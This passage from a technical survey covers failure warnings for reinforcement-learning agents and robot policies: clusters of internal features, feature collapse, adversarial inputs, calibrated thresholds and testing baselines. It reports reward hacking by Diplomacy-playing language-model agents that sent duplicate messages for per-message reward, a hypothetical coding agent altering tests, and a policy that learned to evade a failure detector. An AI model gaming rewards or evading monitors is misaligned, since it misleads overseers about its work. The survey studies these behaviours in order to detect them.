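These comparisons support ActProbe's practical claim better than its explanation. In the only direct comparison, its detector did better on unseen tasks for all four policies. But a probe with thousands of inputs and a few hundred training runs could transfer poorly even if its inputs had nothing to do with scenery. Huang and colleagues found that adding the position and velocity of the robot's hand to ActProbe reduced its AUROC on unseen tasks from 0.73 to 0.63 for OpenVLA and from 0.73 to 0.69 for GR00T, but didn't change it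 for π₀. This suggests that information about a particular layout can hurt, though it doesn't show that this happens in SAFE. A better test would change only the scenery, such as the colour of the table, and measure how much SAFE's score changes when the robot behaves the same way.

Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of sparse features in VLAs, which classed at most one in ten as general and the rest as tied to particular scenes or episodes. They attribute this to averaging over all the tokens in a frame. When they treated tokens separately, they found OpenVLA features whose names still fit in a task that the autoencoder had never processed. Internal features can therefore keep their meaning in a new task, but whether analysts find this may depend on how they combine the tokens. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare MIND with SAFE, FIPER or ActProbe, and MIND's higher AUROCs come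 from different runs and scoring rules.

The two kinds of signal may also work best together. FIPER did better with both than with either alone. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance of each token's last-layer features from the training data with a second detector, and reports that the two detectors catch different failures.

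The SAFE and FIPER studies both tested k-means clusters of internal features, and in both the clusters did worse on average than the other methods that used features from the same source. For someone deciding whether to use clusters, this result matters more than the dispute. Clusters might still help an analyst find situations to examine, but neither study tested that.

### Language-model agents

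Developers also increasingly use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example to write software or play games. One danger is *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the intended work. A coding agent might change the tests instead of fixing the program.

Researchers looked for changes in the behaviour of language-model agents as they were trained to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate by sending messages. They used 1,800 game transcripts from two training runs, one successful and one failed, with 25 batches in each. They ran the transcripts through a language model, Gemma 3 27B, and used an existing sparse autoencoder to turn its activations into about 262,000 possible features per token. Because the same model processed transcripts from every stage of training, the features describe the text the agents produced, not the agents'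 own changing activations.

The researchers added up each feature over a transcript and measured how strongly the total correlated with the batch number. A language model then described the features with the strongest trends and grouped related descriptions into broader hypotheses. These groups are also a kind of cluster, but the language model groups features by meaning instead of grouping states by the distance between their activations.

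One group of features showed that the model, which played France, increasingly took on the role of Napoleon. Another group involved sending too many messages, often duplicates. This was a form of reward hacking, because the agents received a reward of 0.2 for every message. The researchers confirmed it by searching the text for repeated messages. The agents also wrote more duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

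To test the hypotheses, the researchers gave language models pairs of passages and asked which came from later in training. They counted a hypothesis as useful if it significantly improved the answers. This was true of 90% of the grouped hypotheses, 45% of those based on single features and 21% of those a language model produced by summarising transcripts. When 25 people gave 277 responses in a similar task, most of the summary-based hypotheses and some of the feature-based ones made their answers worse. The researchers suggest this was because the examples were too few and too short. People who work on training Diplomacy agents still rated the summary-based hypotheses highest, so people do not necessarily prefer the hypotheses that help.

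In a final test, the researchers added ten of the best hypotheses to the instructions of the original, untrained model. Its average score over 20 games rose by about 14%. This is some evidence that the researchers had found useful behaviour, but instructions of the same length with ten irrelevant hypotheses would make a better comparison than instructions with none.

Most of this validation tests whether a passage comes from early or late in training, not whether a run is safe, and many harmless habits also change during training. The duplicate messages were an exception because the researchers knew how the reward worked and could check the text directly. To look for less obvious reward hacking, an analyst would need runs that an independent check had labelled as honest or hacked.

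The labelled runs for each task should include some with cheating and some without. Otherwise, if agents mostly cheat on hard problems, a probe could score well just by detecting hard problems, as a robot's failure detector can. The test should also include kinds of cheating that were absent from the probe's training data. It should compare the probe with a monitor that reads only the agent's text and actions, to measure how much the activations add.

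## Dangers that the clusters do not show

An agent can be about to fail even when its features lie in the middle of a cluster with a low failure rate. The features may not represent the difference that makes the situation dangerous, or they may barely change when the agent's actions stop having the right effect. Some changes show only across several observations, and some situations never occurred in the recorded runs. A better clustering algorithm can't fix these problems, because the information is missing from the points it groups.

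### When the network discards the difference

Suppose a braking agent observes the gap to the car in front and the road temperature, but is trained only in summer. Temperature never affects its reward in training, so the network may give it a weight of zero. A 40-metre gap then produces identical features at 25°C and at −10°C, so the winter state falls in the same cluster as the summer one. The agent brakes at the same moment in both, although the winter road may be icy.

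*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes *feature collapse*, in which a model's features make different inputs look the same. In its example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are both standard normal, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors. The best classifier ignores x₂, so it treats (1, 1000) like (1, 0), even though an x₂ of 1000 is 1,000 standard deviations from the average. The training data can't show whether this is a mistake, because that depends on what x₂ represents. An extreme medical reading should cause an alarm, but an extreme temperature on a distant planet probably shouldn't. An agent's features can lose important information in the same way when the agent follows a shortcut that already predicts the reward.

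Networks often keep a faint trace of an input they hardly use. If the two features are x₁ and 0.001x₂, the input (1, 1000) is a straight-line distance of 1 from the input (1, 0) in feature space, no more than the usual spread of x₁. Mahalanobis distance puts it 1,000 standard deviations out, but adding a constant of 0.01 to each variance cuts this to 10. If the weight on x₂ is exactly zero, no score computed from these features can detect the difference.

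*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that the best way to measure distance depends on the unfamiliar data. Usually only a few features separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and an analyst who has only familiar examples generally can't tell which features these are.

### Whether distance-preserving training helps

One possible remedy is to train the network so that different inputs keep different features. To try this, van Amersfoort and colleagues used an image classifier that learns a centre for each class and scores a picture by its distance from the nearest centre, much like a score based on k-means. They added a penalty to the training loss,

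λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²,

where K_c(x) measures how close picture x is to centre c, and the gradient ∇ₓ measures how quickly the total changes with the picture. The penalty discourages the network from reacting too strongly to small changes, and also from not reacting at all.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained the classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether its scores separated these from photographs of house numbers. The penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. However, an ordinary classifier, scored by how undecided its output was, reached 0.906, so much of the gain only made up for a weakness of the centre-based design. For separating pictures of clothing from handwritten digits, the best penalty setting raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but the setting used for CIFAR-10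 lowered it to 0.932. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The penalty controls sensitivity in only one direction at each input, so the network could still become insensitive to changes in other directions.

A second method uses *residual* layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it: f(x) = x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, and L is below 1, then

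(1 − L)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − x′‖.

With L = 0.5, inputs that are 10 apart stay at least 5 apart, so they can't collapse together. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two groups of points on a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane onto a line and placed a point far from both groups on top of one of them. A residual network with limited stretching kept that point separate from the groups.

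On the house-number test, two methods improved from 0.498 to 0.959 and from 0.876 to 0.958 with the constraint, but the constrained versions also used a different type of network. An ordinary network of that type scored 0.932, so the constraint may have contributed less than 0.03.

The guarantee doesn't cover these results either, because the researchers set the limit on stretching to 3, which makes the left-hand side of the inequality negative. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), most work of this kind gets better results with L above 1. Shrinking an image inside the network also causes collapse, according to the same paper. For example, if a layer keeps only every second column of pixels, stripes one pixel wide turn into a plain surface.

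Even if a network perfectly preserves the distances between images, those distances might not reflect which changes matter. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1. A cloud that darkens all of them by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 10, while a pedestrian who changes 50 pixels by 0.8 moves it only 5.7. The network would therefore place the image with the cloud farther from the original than the image with the pedestrian.

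In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Postels, Segu and colleagues found that stronger distance constraints did not reliably improve either the detection of unfamiliar images or the prediction of errors. In one test, networks trained on simulated street scenes at midday labelled every pixel of scenes with a lower sun or heavier rain. A method that combined limited stretching with a Gaussian mixture over the features had an AUROC of 0.467 for separating wrong labels from right ones, slightly worse than guessing. The uncertainty in an ordinary network's output reached 0.854. One reason they suggest is that features carry information about correctness, but also much else that can make a correctly labelled pixel look unusual.

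Another approach trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features, to encourage it to keep more information. The evidence is mixed. Postels and colleagues found that stronger reconstruction training was associated with better error prediction on rotated digits. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that features irrelevant to the task could still collapse completely. In its tests, distance constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Keeping more information could also hurt performance. Forcing a network trained on ordinary digits to represent colour made it perform worse on coloured digits. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, warns that the reliability of such methods depends on the architecture and training choices.

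Training that makes clusters tighter can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), adding a loss that pulls each class's features towards their centre worsened the detection of unfamiliar images. The codebook that Zhang and colleagues built into their game-playing agents also pulls states towards cluster centres. Nobody appears to have tested whether it worsens detection too, but tight clusters are not a reason to trust an unfamiliarity score.

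### Checking for collapse

A network can perform well on ordinary test data even when its features have collapsed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows two networks that classify equally well, though only one has collapsed features. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) recommends testing directly for collapse, on features of the scene that the analyst chooses.

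The analyst can change one cue, such as the presence of a pedestrian, and compare how far the features move with the usual distance between two ordinary states in the same cluster. If adding the pedestrian moves the features by 0.2 and ordinary states are about 5 apart, Euclidean distance to the cluster can't be used to detect pedestrians. The analyst should also try Mahalanobis distance, which might detect such a small change. This test only covers cues that someone has thought of.

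Starting from a pretrained network may not help. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) found that pretrained image classifiers lost general information about the kind of image when researchers fine-tuned them on a single kind. A robot policy fine-tuned on demonstrations from one laboratory could similarly stop representing the lighting or the background, though the paper did not test robots. An analyst could also score the observations with a copy of the network saved before fine-tuning. Such networks can be good at recognising new kinds of image, but they are less reliable at recognising new content in a familiar kind.

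### Altered images in the wrong cluster

A deliberate alteration can move an input's features towards a cluster where it doesn't belong. In *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020) compared 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with 1,000 slightly altered to make a network misclassify them. They measured how far the activations of all the internal neurons were from the centre of each class. The altered pictures had moved towards the centre of the class that the network mistook them for, and lay closer to it than other pictures from outside that class did.

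*Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection* (Saha, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that altered pictures were outliers in the class the network assigned them to. For single pictures, its detectors had AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 on handwritten digits and 0.72 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack and the distance measure.

Both findings can be true. If genuine cat pictures lie about 5 units from the cat centre, altered dog pictures about 8 and ordinary dog pictures about 20, the altered pictures have moved into the cat region but are still unusual there. The two studies also used different attacks and measured different things. Saha and colleagues compared the network's output probabilities, not its hidden features, so their detectors may mostly have measured the network's confidence. They also removed ordinary pictures that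 the network had misclassified, which probably made the remaining ones easier to separate from the altered pictures.

Under attack, the nearest cluster can be the wrong one even when a distance score still works. An altered view of a blocked road could fall near the "clear road" cluster, and the analyst would then assign it that cluster's low failure rate. Attacks don't always bring features closer to familiar ones. In Gleave and colleagues' robot games, the adversaries produced the least likely activations of any opponent. Granda and colleagues detected altered pictures from a small set of neurons, but they trained their detector on examples of altered pictures, which an analyst may not have for a new attack. Training an agent against a detector can also weaken the detector. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), a policy learned features that no longer set off a detector when the colour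 of a table changed.

### Stable features and a fragile policy

An agent may use the same neurons as before and still play far worse. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) found this in agents that play *Breakout*. Their convolutional layers, which turn the screen into 3,136 numbers, kept their random starting weights. PPO trained only the later layers, the first of which has 64 neurons. Norton counted a neuron in this layer as active if its average activation was above 0.01.

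Three agents trained in a version of the game that always carried out the action they chose. Norton then tested each for 100 episodes in that version and another 100 in a version with a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action instead. The average number of active neurons hardly changed, from 22.0 to 21.7, and no agent's count changed by more than four. Switching off the active neurons reduced the agents to random play in both versions, so they still depended on them. But the scores fell sharply:

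| Agent | Score without repeats | Score with repeats | Participation ratio without repeats | Participation ratio with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 351 | 26 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Second | 303 | 26 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| Third | 221 | 130 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

The *participation ratio* describes how many independent directions the activations of the next layer use. It is

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10, and one variance that dwarfs the others gives a ratio close to 1.

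When the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the one it chose, the paddle can move past the ball. The agent receives the last four screens but not its own earlier actions, so it cannot directly tell that the game has overridden its choice. Norton concludes that the agents' representation was stable but their policies were tuned to a game without repeated actions.

The evidence for stability is coarse. A neuron counts as active whether it has an activation of 1 in 2% of states, which gives an average of 0.02, or in 90% of them. The count could therefore stay the same even if the neurons responded in quite different states. The first agent's participation ratio rose by 41%, so a finer measure might have detected a change. Norton did not group individual states, so we do not know whether the agents' features would have stayed within their usual clusters.

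The scores may also have dropped partly because repeats make the game harder. When Norton gradually introduced repeats during training, three agents built on the first agent's random layers scored only 49 to 63 with repeats, which is better than 26 but far below 351. An agent that trained all its layers with repeats scored 298, so the game is still playable. Even so, an analyst who checked only which neurons were active would have had no warning that two of the three agents would lose more than 90% of their score.

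### Changes that one observation does not reveal

Repeated actions, altered friction, a heavier load and a delay in the controls all change what happens after the agent acts. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes these changes to the environment from cases in which the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training. The paper notes that methods based on uncertainty in the value estimate can't detect changes to the environment.

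Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 40 metres ahead. On a dry road it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and it stops with 15 metres to spare. On a wet road it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. If the agent observes only its speed and the distance, its features when it starts to brake are identical on both roads, so both cases fall in the same cluster. That cluster's failure rate could be zero if it was measured only on dry roads.

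The difference appears in the next observations. After a second of braking, the car should be travelling at 12 metres per second with 24 metres left. On the wet road it is travelling at 16 with 22 metres left. Both states may belong to familiar clusters, but the second rarely follows full braking from the first position. An analyst can measure this with

u = −Σₜ ln P(cₜ₊₁ | cₜ, aₜ),

where cₜ is the cluster at step t, aₜ is the action, and P is how often that change of cluster followed that action in ordinary runs. A change that happened 95% of the time adds 0.05 to the total, and one that happened 1% of the time adds 4.6. Zahavy and colleagues' "eject button" also used movements between clusters .

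In this example, the warning comes too late. The car would have needed 50 metres to stop on the wet road, so the collision was already unavoidable when it started to brake. A longer record of steady driving might not have helped either, because at constant speed a wet road can produce the same observations as a dry one. The observations can differ only after the agent does something that depends on friction, such as braking lightly.

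A delay is easier to find by comparing actions with their effects. If a command used to change the car's speed on the next step and now does so three steps later, an analyst can see the delay by lining up the record of commands with the record of speeds.

Published results suggest that records over time help detect some changes but not others. In a further comparison by Mittag and colleagues, a detector based on time-series features scored 0.917 when the environment's dynamics changed in scale, compared with 0.835 for Mahalanobis distance from a single state. Mahalanobis distance still did fairly well, presumably because altered dynamics eventually take the agent to unusual states. It did better than the time-series features when the change broke the usual correlations between observed variables, scoring about 0.90 in two sets of tests, compared with 0.84 and 0.79. Aljaafari and colleagues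 argue from their own results that many different changes affect a few simple statistics of a run, such as its average. All these detectors used observations, not hidden features.

An agent with a memory gathers information over time by itself, but training encourages it to keep only what helps it earn reward. If friction never varied in training, the agent's memory need not track how well the brakes work. Its features can then be the same for sequences of observations that differ in friction, just as they can be the same for different single observations. Varying the friction during training would encourage the agent to represent it.

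### Situations that no run reached

Clusters can contain only what the analyst recorded. A set of 2,000 independent rollouts has a 14% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts, and an 82% chance of missing one that occurs once in 10,000. If the rollouts come from a simulator that has no snow, none of them will include snow, however many the analyst adds.

The analyst can estimate how much the rollouts have missed by using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The analyst divides the possible states into fixed groups, such as SMARLA's buckets, and counts the groups that only one rollout visited. This count divided by the number of rollouts is roughly the number of new groups to expect in the next rollout. If 60 groups appear in only one of 2,000 rollouts, the next rollout should add about 0.03 new groups, or one every 33 rollouts.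 The estimate doesn't show whether the new groups are dangerous, and it applies only while the environment stays the same.

An unfamiliarity score may rise when the deployed agent reaches a new situation, provided that the features haven't collapsed, but that is too late for a decision made before deployment. The score is also hard to tune in advance. As van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, there is no suitable test set for an unusually difficult traffic situation or a scan that shows a new disease. The analyst has to look for such situations outside the recordings, for example by reading accident reports or asking people who know where the agent will work, and then build them in the simulator. Until the agent has run in those situations, an empty region of the map shows only that no recorded run went there.

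## Testing the warning and using it in a release decision

A flagged cluster or a high unfamiliarity score is useful as a warning only if it predicts failures in rollouts that the analyst didn't use to build it. It should also predict them better than signals that are easier to compute, and early enough for someone to act. The order of the tests matters because the analyst is tempted to adjust the warning every time they look at the results.

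### Fixing the warning before the test

The analyst first writes down what counts as a failure and freezes everything the warning depends on, including the agent's weights, the choice of layer, the scaling, the clusters, the thresholds and the software. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that OpenVLA completed 30% of 20 simulated runs with a modified copy of a standard software library and 85.6% of 250 runs with the original, although both copies had the same version number. Testing a warning with the modified copy would have measured how well the warning predicts failures that the agent doesn't have with the original.

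The analyst first runs new rollouts under ordinary conditions to check whether the high failure rates in the flagged clusters were due to chance. The analyst then tests the warning under kinds of change that were not used for tuning. For example, if the analyst chose the threshold using weaker engines, a test with an even weaker engine shows much less than a test with delayed controls. If several kinds of change are available, the analyst can tune on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each kind.

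An analyst who varies only the lighting and the positions of objects would miss an agent's sensitivity to how its instructions are worded. When Li and colleagues reworded OpenVLA's instructions while trying to preserve their meaning, its success rate fell from 85.6% to 47.6%. One of the researchers later judged that about a third of all the new wordings in the study did change the task, but OpenVLA's success rate fell almost as much on the rest.

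The last test uses an agent retrained with a new random seed. The old clusters don't apply to the new agent, so the analyst repeats the whole procedure with the same settings and checks whether the new warning works as well as the old one. If the procedure gives a useful warning for only one of five retrained agents, there is little reason to rely on it for the next version.

If the analyst changes the warning after any of these tests, the rollouts from that test become tuning data and the next test needs fresh ones. When failures are rare, each test needs many rollouts. For example, if the agent fails once in 1,000 rollouts, collecting 20 failures takes about 20,000 rollouts. Even then, if the warning catches 18 of the 20, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 70% to 97%.

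### Measuring detection, false alarms and lead time

Most studies score a warning by whole rollouts. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for example, counts a failed rollout as detected if the alarm goes off at any step, and a successful rollout as a false alarm on the same terms. This gives four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Failed rollouts with an alarm ÷ all failed rollouts |
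| False-alarm rate | Successful rollouts with an alarm ÷ all successful rollouts |
| Precision | Failed rollouts with an alarm ÷ all rollouts with an alarm |
| Lead time | Step of the failure − step of the first alarm |

An alarm counts as a detection whether it comes one step or 50 steps before a crash. If a backup controller needs 20 steps to stop the car, the analyst should count only alarms with a lead time of at least 20 steps. Reducing false alarms usually shortens the lead time. When Zolfagharian and colleagues raised SMARLA's alarm in Cart-Pole only once the predicted probability of failure itself reached 50%, false alarms fell from 11 to two, but the shortest lead time fell from 67 steps to 46. That rule would be better for a backup that needs 40 steps, but its alarms would sometimes come too late for one that needs 60.

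*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines accuracy and speed in one number. A correct alarm scores 1 − t/T, where t is the step at which it goes off and T is the maximum length of a run, and a successful run without an alarm scores 1. The measure averages the scores separately for failed and successful runs, then takes the mean of the two averages. An alarm that always goes off at the first step scores 0.50, and so does one that never goes off. FIPER scored 0.65 and the k-means method 0.57, so neither scored far above these trivial rules. This measure, like FIPER's detection times, counts time from the start of the run, so it doesn't capture lead time.

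### How rare failures affect precision

Precision depends on how often the agent fails as well as on the detector:

precision = Dp / (Dp + F(1 − p)),

where D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the share of rollouts that fail. In an invented example, a detector catches 90% of failures and falsely flags 5% of safe rollouts:

| | 1 in 10 rollouts fails | 1 in 1,000 rollouts fails |
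|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Failures with an alarm | 90 | 90 |
| Safe rollouts with an alarm | 45 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 67% | 1.8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A test set with many failures, which researchers often create on purpose, can therefore make an alarm look far more trustworthy than it will be in use.

Whether a precision of 1.8% is acceptable depends on what the alarm is for. An analyst looking for faults in a simulator would find failures about 18 times as often among the flagged rollouts as among all rollouts, which saves a lot of work. A warehouse robot that stops at every alarm would make about 55 unnecessary stops for each justified one, and its operators would probably start to ignore the alarm. For half of the alarms to be correct at this failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. Showing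 with 95% confidence that it is that low would take about 3,300 successful rollouts with no false alarms.

### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* uses successful rollouts to set a threshold with a limit on the false-alarm rate. The version in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that is easiest to follow starts with the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, δ. The analyst records M new successful rollouts and notes the highest score in each. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these M scores, where

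k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.

With 50 rollouts and δ = 10%, k is 46, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. If the next successful rollout is independent and comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It passes the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which happens with probability 5/51, or 9.8%. This holds for any distribution of scores, so the features don't have to form Gaussian clusters.

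A limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration rollouts, and ten rollouts can't support a limit below 1/11, or 9.1%. The paper averages its results over limits from 1% to 10%, but its two real-robot tasks had only ten calibration rollouts each, so only the loosest limit could have come with a guarantee on those tasks. The 9.8% is also an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that the analyst might have recorded. For any one set, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 6% or 14%.

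The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the alarm catches many failures. Random scores would also satisfy it, yet catch only about 10% of failures. The calibration rollouts must also be separate from those used to build the score. Ahmed and colleagues set MIND's threshold so that a small fixed share of successful runs would cause a false alarm, but they had trained the probe on the same runs. A probe usually gives its own training runs more favourable scores than new ones, so this tends to set the threshold too low. MIND partly compensates by raising the alarm only if the score stays above the threshold for several frames in a row.

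The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because the next rollout is then not equally likely to take each place in the ranking. FIPER's conformal thresholds were set for false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, but it falsely flagged 13% to 16% of successful runs, many of which took place under changed conditions.

Li and colleagues measured larger errors. Their score measured how much a robot policy's planned actions differed across wordings of the same instruction. They set the threshold so that 10% of readings from successful runs should exceed it, but 39% did on a different group of tasks. When they calibrated and tested within one group, 15.6% of readings exceeded the threshold in ordinary runs, but 33.3% did when the controller acted on the score. The controller replanned more often when disagreement was high, so it took more readings in the situations that produced high scores.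 An analyst therefore has to test an alarm together with whatever it triggers. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions can restore the guarantee for those conditions, but only if someone has foreseen the change.

### Cheap signals that the clusters should beat

Producing a warning from clusters requires recording features, reducing them and checking that the clusters are stable. To see whether the warning is worth this work, the analyst should compare it with simpler warnings on the same rollouts and at the same false-alarm rate.

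One option is the agent's uncertainty about its next action. For a policy that gives each action a probability, this can be the entropy,

H = −Σₐ π(a | s) ln π(a | s),

which is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. In the FIPER tests, uncertainty about actions predicted failure better on average than distance to clusters did. If the agent estimates values, another option is an alarm that goes off when the expected reward drops below a threshold. Equally fine clusters of the raw observations belong in the comparison too.

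Elapsed time is the simplest signal and can be the most misleading, because failing runs in LIBERO last until the time limit. Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that plans eight steps at a time, on 500 simulated runs. Successful runs took a median of 13 plans and failed runs took 28. Simply counting the plans therefore separated failures from successes perfectly. They compared this count with three measures of how much the planned actions changed when they altered the policy's input or activations, and with a measure of how well successive plans agreed:

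| Signal | AUROC, whole run | AUROC, first five plans | AUROC, first five plans, extra object in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 1.00 | No information | No information |
| Effect of rewording the instruction | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Effect of altering the image | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Effect of noise in the hidden activations | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

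Over the first five plans, which every run reached, none of the signals was clearly better than chance, although two looked perfect over whole runs. With only 14 failures in 500 runs, this doesn't show that the signals were useless. In the version with an extra object, 51 runs failed, and the effect of rewording was the only signal clearly better than chance. Catching 80% of the failures with it would still have meant falsely flagging 67.5% of the successful runs.

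To test later warnings fairly, Li and colleagues compared only runs that were still going at the same point. By about the twelfth plan, the effect of noise in the activations and the disagreement between plans predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79. Internal activations contained some information about failure, but it became useful only after many successful runs had ended.

A stricter test of the clusters is to combine the signals that are easy to compute in one small model, then add the cluster label and check whether predictions on new rollouts improve. If they don't, the clusters add nothing to the warning.

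When testers use clusters to choose which situations to test, the natural baseline is random testing with the same number of rollouts. Another useful baseline is the same search without the clusters. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, ran both baselines for MDPFuzz, a tool that used Gaussian mixtures to steer tests towards unfamiliar behaviour. MDPFuzz makes small random changes to earlier starting conditions. It keeps a changed condition for further use if the agent then earns less reward or passes through a sequence of states to which the mixtures assign low probability. The tool's creators had reported that the mixtures helped it find more failures.

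The replication ran 5,000 tests per method in each of seven tasks. The search without mixtures found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in every task, including 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more in a driving simulator. The mixtures also more than doubled the running time in six of the tasks. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of the mixtures' main settings, and none justified using the mixtures. They also found errors in the original code, including one that stored the final states of test runs instead of the starting states.

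These mixtures described observed states, so hidden features might still guide a search better. But the original result seemed to support using unfamiliarity to guide the search, until a careful comparison with the unguided search overturned it. Studies that use clusters to find failures need the same comparison.

### Following up a flagged cluster

In the earlier braking example, 30% of the rollouts that entered a cluster with a pedestrian 40 metres ahead ended in a collision. If this rate holds on new rollouts, the next step is to find out how the collisions differ from the safe runs.

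The analyst can take 50 of the cluster's states, each from a different rollout, and run the agent 20 times from each. If 30% of the runs end in a collision, 15 of the states might always lead to one and the other 35 never, which would mean the cluster mixes two situations that the analyst should separate. Alternatively, each state might lead to a collision about 30% of the time, with the outcome depending on what happens later, such as whether the pedestrian speeds up. If the simulator and the agent have no randomness, all 20 runs from a state will be identical, so the analyst has to vary the conditions. An agent with a memory must also start each run with the memory it had at that state in the original rollout.

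To find out what the failures depend on, the analyst makes small changes to one quantity in the states at a time, such as the pedestrian's speed or the friction of the road, and records the failure rate. If the rate rises from 30% to 80% when the pedestrian walks slightly faster, walking speed is a good candidate for a wider search.

This search can work like the version of MDPFuzz without mixtures. It measures each starting state's *sensitivity*,

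|R(s) − R(s + Δs)|,

where R is the total reward of a run and Δs a small random change, and picks states for further changes in proportion to it. A state whose reward shifts by 50 is thus five times as likely to come up as one whose reward shifts by 10. For a safety test, changes in the failure rate or in the closest distance to the pedestrian may be more useful than changes in reward. The analyst should discard impossible scenes, such as a pedestrian inside a parked car.

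In a simulated spacecraft-landing task where only about 0.5% of starting conditions led to failure, Mazouni and Gotlieb found that neither version of the local search did better than random testing. They then tested four million evenly spaced starting conditions and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, which the searches should have been able to exploit. So even if a search around a flagged cluster finds nothing worse, there may still be worse cases nearby.

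The repair depends on the cause. If the agent rarely met pedestrians in training, more training on crossings may help, but if the reward hardly penalises near misses, it needs changing before any retraining. To test the repair, the analyst should first measure how much outcomes vary between runs of the unrepaired agent, then run the old and new agents from the same starting states. When Li and colleagues ran one unchanged robot policy twice from the same 500 starting states, small numerical differences in the computation changed the outcome in 4% of the runs. A repair that changes the outcome in only 4% of runs may therefore have had no effect.

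Retraining also changes the internal features, so the analyst has to record new rollouts, form new clusters and look for new weaknesses as well as the old one. For example, the runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained against one adversary became vulnerable to another that tripped it, so checking only the original weakness would have made the repair look successful.

### Checking how easily the action changes

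A method that doesn't use hidden features can provide an independent check on a flagged cluster. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, measure how much a state can change before the agent chooses a different action. The analyst describes each state by a few factors. Some are numerical, such as a position, and others are categories, such as a direction. The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + number of categories that differ,

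where the sum runs over the numerical factors. Moving the agent by one cell or turning it to face another direction therefore adds 1.

The algorithm starts from one state and queries the policy for its action in every state at distance 1. It continues outwards from the states where the action is the same and stops wherever the action differs. The connected states with the same action form the *robustness region*. The closest states with a different action are the *minimal counterfactuals*, which show the smallest changes that alter the decision. The results are exact for the chosen factors because the algorithm queries the policy instead of a simplified model of it.

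Elashkin and Grumberg tested a PPO agent that crosses an empty 6-by-6 room in MiniGrid, and DQN agents in Taxi, a small grid world in which a taxi has to collect a passenger:

| Situation | Chosen action | States in region |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, agent at (1, 2), goal at (4, 4) | Move forward | 16 |
| MiniGrid, agent at (2, 1), goal at (4, 4) | Move forward | 2 |
| Taxi at the passenger, untrained agent | Drive into a wall | 9 |
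| Taxi at the passenger, trained agent | Pick up the passenger | 3 |
| Taxi away from the passenger, half-trained agent | Drive the wrong way | 1 |
| Taxi away from the passenger, trained agent | Drive the right way | 125 |

In MiniGrid, the agent moves forward in both situations, but in the second, a one-cell shift makes it turn instead. Elashkin and Grumberg take this as a sign of brittleness. They may be right, but an empty room often has several routes of similar length, so a different action wouldn't necessarily make the agent fail. The comparison doesn't include a failure rate for either state.

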